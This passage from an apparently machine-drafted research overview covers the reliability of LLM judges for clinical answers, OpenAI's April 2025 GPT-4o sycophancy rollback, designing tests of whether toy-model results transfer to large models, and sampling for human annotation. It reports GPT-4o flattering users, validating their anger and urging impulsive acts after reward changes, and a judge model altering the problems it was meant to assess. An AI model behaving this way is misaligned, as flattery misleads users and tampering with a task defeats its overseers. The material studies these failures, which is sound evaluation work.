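This result is far better than the one in CLExEval, but the table overstates the judges' performance because the best judge for each task was chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. A hospital that chose Claude for its results on emergency cases would not have known about its low agreement on the landmark cases without physicians' scores for that task.

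The stronger judges were often too strict. On the journal cases, physicians gave an average of 88% of the available points, while the three judges gave between 71% and 80%. *ClinConsensus* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than either of two expert groups did.

Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks. On the journal cases it reached 92%, the same as the physicians. A judge trained this way also learns the scoring habits of those particular physicians, including any leniency.

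Stronger judges do best when they mainly have to find something in a text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 handled tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from an answer and finding a diagnosis's position in a list. A clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, although all the answers came from one model.

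The agreement figures for the newer judges can't be compared directly with CLExEval's pass rates, because raw agreement can be high even when a judge misses many of the rare faults. If physicians reject 10 of 100 answers, a judge that passes 5 of those 10 can still reach 95% agreement.

An LLM judge that performs well on one criterion may not perform well on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

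### Shared blind spots and persuasive style

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends greatly on whether the judge has to match any one expert or the majority. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

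Models from the same family learn from similar data, so they tend to have the same gaps. If a model and its judge both learned an outdated drug dose, the judge won't catch the error when the model recommends it. Hiding which model wrote the answer doesn't help, because the judge would approve the same dose from any model.

Adding a second judge may not help much either, because both judges may miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors, together they will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the full 10% if their misses are identical. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, so a weakness they share could affect much of the field.

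A shared blind spot is different from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own outputs. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three judges, but all three could still miss the same errors. Ajmal and colleagues report that HuatuoGPT scored its own outputs 0.096 higher than the other judges did, which they call self-preference. But HuatuoGPT passed every failure for which it gave a valid score, so it may be lenient towards all models' outputs.

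The judges in CLExEval had been given the correct diagnoses, so shared ignorance also can't explain why they approved wrong ones. They more likely confused style with substance. Li and colleagues found studies in which judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, or treated clear organisation as completeness and an assertive tone as expertise. GPT-4o-mini's list of five diagnoses for the newborn is fluent, clearly organised and assertive.

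Judges can also make things up. In one study in the review, a GPT-4o judge "solved" matching tasks by changing the problems it was supposed to assess. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, agreed well with people when checking medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

Clinical guidelines or the patient's records could supply some information the judge lacks, but only 6 of the 134 studies retrieved such material for their judges.

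### Consistent judges that are wrong

Researchers sometimes check an LLM judge by having it score the same text again, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with Claude Haiku 4.5. But a judge that misreads an answer the same way each time will pass this check.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and reliability separately. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to general questions, none of them specifically clinical. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored each answer three times.

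| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA's scores were more consistent than Qwen's when the judging was repeated, but they were further from the human scores. On mathematics, their correlation with the human scores was only 0.026. The two judges also agreed with each other (correlation 0.531) more than either agreed with people, so using one to check the other would have given false reassurance.

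The human annotators' scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. That may be because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad, and agreement would probably be lower on subtle clinical faults. The study covers only two small judges, but its main point doesn't depend on their size, because any model that runs without randomness will repeat its mistakes exactly.

Inconsistency is more informative, because a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. When the answers were similar in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People were also inconsistent, on about a third of pairs in the harder tasks.

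## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

No product launch depended on the physicians' scores in the clinical studies. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version had good metrics, but some testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them when the facts didn't justify it.

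Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that when a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. More worryingly, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

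### How the model became more sycophantic

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score GPT-4o's responses during the reinforcement learning stage of an update. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

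A made-up example shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Reward used in training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% primary, 20% one new signal | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% primary, 20% each new signal | 0.64 | 0.72 |

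The frank answer still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but adding both makes training favour flattery. One change shrank the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.06, so a test for sycophancy might have given some warning. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and memory and fresher data are not reward signals, so the actual changes may have interacted quite differently.

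In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was too easy to exploit. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but it is less clear who clicks thumbs-up and why. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response.

Later evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement depends on the setting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to grade how strongly responses agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on pairs of responses, the preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators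 from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was 1.5 points. The two datasets differed much more when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, with a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Neither collection contains ChatGPT's thumbs data, but Chatbot Arena is closer to it, since its voters are users choosing the answer they like. The results make OpenAI's explanation plausible but don't confirm it. Even a weak preference could matter if training optimizes strongly for it.

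Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on rewards from an LLM judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meant reward can increase sycophancy in a model with 3 billion parameters, but we can't infer from it how large the effect was in GPT-4o.

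### What each check could detect

OpenAI used four kinds of checks before a launch. The table's first two columns follow OpenAI's account, and the last is mostly inferred from what each check measured.

| Check | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Any behaviour without a test set |
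| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Long sessions with the model by experts who knew its intended behaviour | How common a problem is across all users |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Bad advice to a well-meaning user about an ordinary subject |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Whether users liked an answer because it was good or because it flattered them |

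The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI could have built a test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, was about avoiding sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed such a test in 2022.

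Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown. The answer depends on which kind of sycophancy the test measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three public benchmarks. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and another how often it agrees with the user's opinions. The third checks whether the model validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. A model could defend a correct sum against every objection and still praise the cereal cafe, so the first benchmark alone might have missed the problem.

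### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations also looked good.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their subjective impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later said that launching was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its other checks missed.

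Lambert finds the choice understandable. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. With so many numbers, it is easy to assume that they cover everything important. But Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

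The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about unearned praise, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

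### Quick approval and considered judgement

Thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences also come from people, so the testers' doubts conflicted with another kind of human judgement. OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings and preferences, which were easier to count.

A user can rate an answer with one quick click, and the answer is usually to their own question. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant has a reason to like the answer and may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. Users also see only their own conversations. The testers had spent much longer with the model, had no plan of their own at stake, and knew that OpenAI didn't want it to flatter people.

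Users may well have preferred HH on average, as the A/B tests indicated, even though the most vocal ones hated it. The error was to treat that preference as a measure of whether the model was behaving well. Testing HH on ten times as many users would have made the estimate of their preference more precise without correcting that error.

Ordinary users could also make considered judgements. They compared conversations and asked the chatbot about deliberately silly ideas, and their complaints exposed the problem within days. A company could get similar information before a launch by asking users different questions, such as whether an answer pointed out the main weakness in their plan, or whether they still thought it was good advice a week later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more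 weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much the episode proves

Most of this comes from OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, written after the fact. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many had doubts, and it quotes only one word of what they said, "felt". After a bad launch, even a vague remark can look like a clear warning.

The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH felt off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was too eager to validate users. If the employees are right, the company ignored a specific objection rather than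 a vague feeling. But the two accounts may describe different testers or different stages of the review.

The cause is also uncertain, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included the March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. But the statement of 29 April describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so it is unclear how new the reward was.

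Nobody has reported how often testers had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. If all five had felt slightly off to testers, their doubts about HH would not have been evidence of a problem. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but people tend to remember the anecdotes that proved correct. A company can measure how often its testers raise false alarms. Without that figure, the episode can't show that expert impressions should generally overrule metrics.

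The episode does support a weaker rule, that a serious objection from people who know the intended behaviour should delay a launch long enough to test it. OpenAI's testers could have given the old and new versions 200 weak business plans and counted how often each version objected. A delay can be justified even if most such objections are wrong. If a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a short delay, and the test reliably catches the problem, delaying is worthwhile when more than one objection in 20 is correct.

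### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would block a launch if qualitative signals or indirect measurements indicated behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

The sycophancy tests soon appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model. On a fixed set of prompts, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common from the standard model than from the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy as well as approval in its A/B tests, which is the most direct correction of the April mistake.

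However, the company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. A good result is weaker evidence if the test resembles the reward, as with translation systems trained on a metric. The card doesn't say how similar the test and the reward were or whether people checked the scores. Outside studies also found improvement, though in related behaviour rather than on the same score. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions one by the nonprofit lab Transluce, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

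Later system cards put more emphasis on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) cover default ChatGPT models. Their safety sections report simulated conversations about emotional reliance but no separate sycophancy score, so readers can't use them to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

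Memory may need more attention than OpenAI gave it in 2025, when the company said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, and each test covered a single reply, so the effect in real conversations could be larger or smaller.

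OpenAI seems to have partly kept its promise to try models on volunteers. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release, though these partners may not resemble ordinary users.

The promise to block launches is harder to check, because system cards describe only models that OpenAI released. The August 2026 update is a partial test. The new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI launched it after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025, because the simulations were deliberately difficult and the online check measured bad responses rather than popularity. Still, OpenAI again launched a model while one of its checks showed a problem, and said it would investigate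 the disagreement between the checks afterwards.

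## Designing a test of whether a small-scale result transfers

A researcher with a toy network has to predict the behaviour of a model that may not exist yet and that nobody will want to train twice, whereas a company about to launch a model can test it directly. Vague predictions make the researcher's task harder. In the debate over gradient descent and in-context learning, for example, failing to find the mechanism in one part of a model never ruled out that it was in another. It helps to commit to a specific prediction first and then move towards the target model in small steps, so that the researcher can identify the cause of a failure.

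### State the effect as a difference

König and colleagues define the quantity to predict as a treatment effect, the average outcome with a change minus the average outcome without it:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

The training recipe $\psi$ is everything about training that the developer controls, such as the architecture and the data. The treatment $a$ is a change to that recipe, and $\varnothing$ means no change. The outcome $y$ is whatever the researcher measures, so $y(a)$ is its value after training with the change and $y(\varnothing)$ is its value after training without it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance variation, which a researcher estimates by repeating the training with different random seeds. The vertical bar means "given", so both averages are for the same recipe.

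In a hypothetical study, a toy transformer trained only on addition does better when its training examples show the intermediate steps, and a researcher predicts that worked problems would also help a language model. The treatment replaces 1% of the pre-training text with worked problems, and the outcome is the percentage of 2,000 word problems that the model solves. If the models average 46% with the change and 42% without it, $\tau$ is 4 percentage points. Without a control, the researcher couldn't tell whether the change had helped a large model that scored 80%, because large models solve more problems anyway.

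The researcher can measure $\tau$ only for a scaled-down recipe, $\psi'$, so they have to predict how the effect under $\psi'$ relates to the effect under $\psi$. They might predict that the effect keeps its sign, keeps its size, or changes with scale along a particular curve. An improvement of 0.3 points under $\psi$ would confirm that the effect kept its sign but would be too small to be useful to a developer.

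The test should also specify the direction of the treatment, such as whether it adds or removes evidence for a rule. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models of 11.5 million parameters that learned a grammatical rule and then lost it during the same run. Given "Sue cried because", a model trained on web text learned to prefer "she" to "he", and scored 0.94 on unseen test items by step 925. By step 3,500 it scored near zero, although the evidence for the rule was still in the data. Models trained on a collection of simple stories normally kept the rule, but lost it when the researchers reversed the pronouns that supported it. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not bring the rule back. An experiment that removes something from the training data may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding it.

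### Change one assumption at a time

A toy network usually differs from the target in several ways at once. The researcher can list the differences and introduce them one by one in an intermediate model that is large enough to learn from real text but small enough to train dozens of times. The list for the invented study might look like this.

| Toy network | Target model | Change to the intermediate model |
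|---|---|---|
| All the training data is arithmetic | Arithmetic is a tiny part of the text | Cut the share of worked problems from 100% to 1% |
| Every digit is a separate token | One token can hold several digits | Use the target's tokens |
| Problems are equations | Problems are in ordinary sentences | Rewrite the problems in words |
| Pre-training only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow | Add a short version of both |

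If the researcher made all four changes together and the effect disappeared, they couldn't tell which change was responsible. If the effect disappears only with the new tokens, the researcher can predict which targets will show the effect. Two changes can also remove the effect in combination even if neither does so alone, so the last version of the intermediate model should include all four.

In Li and Sreedhar's experiments, the pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on the simple stories and in none on web text. They suspected that the frequency of supporting evidence was responsible, but the two collections differ in many other ways. In one control, they used the stories with the optimizer settings from the web runs. The rule survived, so those settings alone could not explain its loss on web text. They then edited only the stories' evidence for another rule, the choice between "a" and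 "an". Accuracy fell steadily as they changed "an" to "a" before more words that start with a vowel.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Accuracy on the rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

That is much stronger evidence about frequency than the comparison between stories and web text.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, started from a toy network closer to the invented one, a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that learned to add four numbers. It learned the digits from the highest down to the units, the opposite of how people learn to carry. They report similar behaviour with other ways of encoding position, in larger models, in pre-trained models and when the models wrote out intermediate steps. They then tested modern language models on school maths problems lengthened with extra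 clauses. This comparison is weaker because both the task and the outcome are different. A finished model's mistakes on a long word problem can't be used to tell the order in which it learned its digits, and many other weaknesses could cause those mistakes.

### Measure several sizes and hold back the largest

The test has to use the same outcome measure at every model size, which is difficult when small models score no better than chance. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in an open research project's Delphi family, reports that accuracy and similar scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ training operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Researchers can therefore record both at every size. If they switched from one measure to the other between sizes, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the effect or from the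 new measure.

Checking for a straight-line trend takes at least three model sizes, since any two points lie on a line. Each size needs its own tuning because the best settings change as models grow. At each size, the versions with and without the treatment should get the same number of tuning attempts. Otherwise, any difference between them may come from the extra tuning.

Repeated runs help show how much of a difference could be due to chance. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point. With eight runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/8 + 1/8} = 0.5$ points. With one run of each, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so even a true effect of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

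*Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), which predicts how well different mixtures of training text will work, found that results from smaller models helped more the closer those models were in size to the target model. Once results from a fairly close size were available, adding those from much smaller models made little difference. A fourth size close to the target is therefore probably a better use of computation than many tiny models, although each run takes far more of it.

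Researchers should leave the largest models out of the analysis until the prediction is final. *Skaling* (2026), a paper on the formula for scaling laws, held back its three largest model sizes, from 4.5 to 6.4 billion parameters, along with seven runs that went up to 25 billion. Lourie and colleagues also had a middle group, with 67 to 134 million parameters, between the models they fitted and the one they tested on. A middle group lets researchers compare formulas without using the final test model.

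If a researcher sees the held-out result for the largest model and then changes the formula, that result can no longer serve as an independent test, because it helped shape the formula. Registration guards against this by having the researcher deposit a dated copy of the prediction, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the result, so that others can check whether anything changed.

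### Decide in advance what would count as failure

A registered prediction can still be reinterpreted to fit the results if nobody has said what would refute it. Before scoring any test data, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, set out replacement wording for each claim that might fail. Nine of the 13 registered outcomes held exactly as specified.

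One of their claims was that larger models would be no better than smaller ones at describing themselves. The researchers had decided in advance that an advantage below 0.05 would count as no improvement. The measured advantage was 0.02, within that limit, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17 and so included advantages more than three times the limit. They therefore downgraded the claim. Without the limit, they could easily have presented an imprecise result as evidence that size makes no difference.

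A test also needs a rule for near misses. When a clear trend missed its registered threshold, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of language and vision models, reports it as a miss and gives its size. Readers can then still learn from the missed prediction, and the researchers can't lower the threshold afterwards. The paper also labels analyses exploratory if they had no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if their claims came after the result.

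Some results should not count for or against transfer. Li and Sreedhar registered checks on unrelated skills, so that a rule's collapse would not count if their edit had damaged the model more widely. One edit failed a check, and they discarded its result even though it would have counted as a correct prediction.

### An invented extrapolation to 400 billion parameters

Suppose the worked problems raise the score by 2 points at 10⁸ parameters, 4 at 10⁹ and 6 at 10¹⁰, each with a standard error of 0.5. These numbers are invented, like the study. The effect grows by 2 points with every tenfold increase in size, so with $x$ as the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, the fitted line is

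$$\hat{\tau}(x) = 4 + 2(x - 9)$$

For 400 billion parameters, $x$ is about 11.6 and the predicted effect is 9.2 points. The standard error of the gap between the prediction and the target's measured effect is

$$0.5\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{(11.6 - 9)^2}{2} + 1} \approx 1.09$$

The first term under the root comes from uncertainty in the average of the three measurements. The second comes from uncertainty in the slope, and it grows with the target's distance from the measured sizes. Its denominator is the sum of the squared distances of 8, 9 and 10 from their average. The 1 accounts for the target's own measurement error, also assumed to be 0.5 points. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.1, or 7.1 to 11.3 points.

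A standard error of 0.5 is optimistic for the target model. If large models vary from run to run as much as small ones, reaching it would require training the 400-billion-parameter model 16 times. With one run of each version, the interval widens to ±3.4.

The 95% interval also understates the uncertainty about the trend, because it assumes a straight line. The three measurements lie exactly on a line, but true effects of 1.7, 4.4 and 5.7 points would each be within one standard error of them. A smooth curve through those values peaks at 5.8 points, at about 27 billion parameters, and falls to 4.9 by 400 billion. Allowing the fitted curve to bend once makes the interval nearly four times as wide.

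| Assumption about the trend | Target runs of each version | 95% interval for the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Straight line | 1 | 5.8 to 12.6 |
| Curve with one bend | 8 | 1.6 to 16.8 |

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the uncertainty band around a forecast of loss is valid only if the assumed curve is right.

None of these intervals accounts for a threshold or a sharp reversal. Suppose models above 100 billion parameters learn the method from ordinary text and solve 95% of the problems without the treatment. The treatment can then add at most 5 points, even if the line predicts more. Results at the three smaller sizes would not reveal this, just as results from models before GPT-4 did not reveal that the decline on Hindsight Neglect would reverse. More seeds at the same three sizes would narrow the interval and make the forecast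 look safer without reducing this risk.

A fourth measurement at 100 billion parameters would help more. If it had the same precision and fell on the line, the straight-line interval would shrink to about ±1.4. More importantly, the researcher would have checked most of the range in which a threshold could lie, though not the last fourfold increase in parameters.

Before starting the target runs, the researcher could register two claims, that the trend holds and that worked problems are worth adding. An effect outside 7.1 to 11.3 points would count against the first claim, and an effect whose confidence interval lay entirely below 2 points would count against the second. A result of 5 points would then refute the first claim but not the second. Registering both in advance would prevent later disputes about which one the study was testing.

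### Two predictions registered before the larger test

Li and Sreedhar registered predictions about larger models and then ran the same test items on OLMo-1B and on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all of which other groups had trained on different data. The pronoun rule appeared early in every model and collapsed in the smaller ones. As predicted, the collapse was deepest in the smallest model and disappeared by 410 million parameters. Across five Pythia models, the rank correlation between model size and the rule's survival was 0.894.

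That number is weaker evidence than it seems. It is exactly the value that results when the three largest models tie and the two smallest are in the predicted order. If so, the ordering rests on two models and would come up by chance one time in 20. The predictions of exact amounts did less well. One missed by 0.008, and a prediction about borderline cases also failed.

Still, it is a useful example of how a prediction about the way an effect changes with size can transfer. Generalizing from the 11.5-million-parameter model to say that language models lose this rule would have been wrong for every model from 410 million parameters up. However, the Pythia models were already public, so the value of the registration depends on the researchers' assurance that they hadn't looked at the relevant results first.

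Marin used smaller Delphi models to predict the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and it registered the forecast before anyone could have known the result. The project reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less computation than the run.

This forecast was for one recipe, but a treatment effect is the difference between two recipes. If the loss is about 2.5, an error of 0.2% is 0.005. If two forecasts were off by that much in opposite directions, the estimated difference would be off by 0.01, which could be as large as the improvement a developer hopes to detect.

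### When nobody can retrain the target

Most researchers will never train a 400-billion-parameter model. They can instead fine-tune a finished model, compare models that other people have trained, or look for variation inside a single training run. König and colleagues examine the weaknesses of all three.

Fine-tuning keeps the target's size but replaces the treatment, so the main threat is to construct validity. In the invented study, the researcher could fine-tune a finished model on worked problems. A 10-point gain would show how readily the model adapts to such problems, but not what effect they would have had as 1% of its pre-training text. Continuing to train a checkpoint from partway through pre-training is closer to the original question, but the new material still comes late in training.

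One partial check is to compare the effects of fine-tuning and pre-training on worked problems in a model small enough to do both. If the results differ greatly at a billion parameters, there is little reason to trust fine-tuning as a substitute for pre-training at 400 billion. If they agree, the researcher still has to assume that they also agree in larger models.

Comparing public models requires no training, but it threatens internal validity because models trained on worked problems may also be newer, larger and better funded, and any of these could explain a higher score. A researcher can adjust for such differences only if they are public, and developers often keep the training data secret. Published scores can also be biased. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories test many private versions on a benchmark and publish the best score, which makes their training recipes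 look better than they are.

Pooling many families of models gives a larger sample but can hide differences between them. If worked problems add 6 points in one family and subtract 2 in another, the average gain of 2 points is wrong for both. A family like Pythia avoids much of this problem when the question is about size, because its models share a training recipe. It can't show the effect of worked problems unless some of its models had them and others didn't.

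The third option treats parts of one training run as separate experiments. To study memorisation, a developer could write 2,000 artificial documents, put a random half of them in the training data and compare the model's loss on the two halves. Random assignment removes most of the confounding that affects public models. The main threat is interference, because training on one document changes parameters that can affect the model's loss on another. If the included documents make the excluded ones easier to predict, the comparison will understate the effect of training on a document.

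Inserted material can also change the model under study. König and colleagues report effects ranging from negligible to a 5% drop in accuracy, depending on the strength of the inserted signal. The method also suits only effects that stay fairly local. It can't measure whether worked problems improve arithmetic in general, because a single model has no untreated part to serve as a comparison.

If the prediction is about a finished model's behaviour, a researcher can wait and test it on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using current models to settle the analysis, registering it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and running it on the first eligible release. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, with named model families and perhaps a minimum benchmark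 score. Otherwise the researcher could skip a model that gave an unwanted result.

They tested the idea on tasks where the true effect was zero. In one task, language models had to find AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which were presumed to be written by people. When a prompt and its settings produced a false finding with one model, the finding did not appear with the next model in 73.9% of cases. In a registered test on a model released later, Grok 4.20, six of seven false findings disappeared. But roughly a quarter of the false findings in the first test appeared again with the next model, so repeating a test on one new release is a fairly weak check.

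The same procedure could test a prediction from a toy network. Zhao and colleagues' sorting network sometimes swapped the ends of two similar numbers, so that 5238 and 5241 might come out as 5231 and 5248. A researcher could register a prediction of how often the next eligible model will make this mistake on long lists, and what rate would be too low to support the prediction. The result would show whether the behaviour transfers, but not whether the large model makes the mistake for the same reason as the small one.

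## Designing the human annotation

A program can count swapped digits in a sorted list, but it can't reliably tell whether an answer about a medicine leaves out a warning the patient needed. If a transfer test predicts a fault like that, people have to read at least some of the outputs. Suppose researchers fine-tuned a small model to give shorter health answers, and it began to drop important warnings. They want to know whether the same happens in a large model. They have 10,000 answers from the large model and enough money for people to read several hundred.

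### Random and targeted samples

If every answer has the same chance of selection, the share of faulty answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in all 10,000. But when faults are rare, annotators spend most of their time on good answers. If 2% of the answers are faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain about 10 faulty ones. The researchers could instead select answers that look suspicious, such as those that recommend a medicine without using words like "avoid" or "risk". That gives them more faults to study but exaggerates how common faults are.

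They can do both if they weight the results. In this invented example, a keyword search picks out 500 suspicious answers from 10,000. Annotators read a random 250 of those and a random 250 of the other 9,500.

| Group | Answers | Read | Faults found | Fault rate | Estimated faults in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 250 | 50 | 20% | 100 |
| Other | 9,500 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 76 |
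| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 52 | | 176 |

The raw rate is 52 out of 500, or 10.4%, but the weighted estimate is 1.76%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, where each fault stands for 38 answers. One more fault there would have raised the estimate to 2.14%. Researchers who mainly want the rate should therefore read more of the ordinary-looking answers.

Some faults, such as constant praise, show only across many outputs. To detect them, the researchers should sample sets of outputs, perhaps 20 replies to different weak business plans, and have an annotator judge each set as a whole.

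### Hiding models and earlier verdicts

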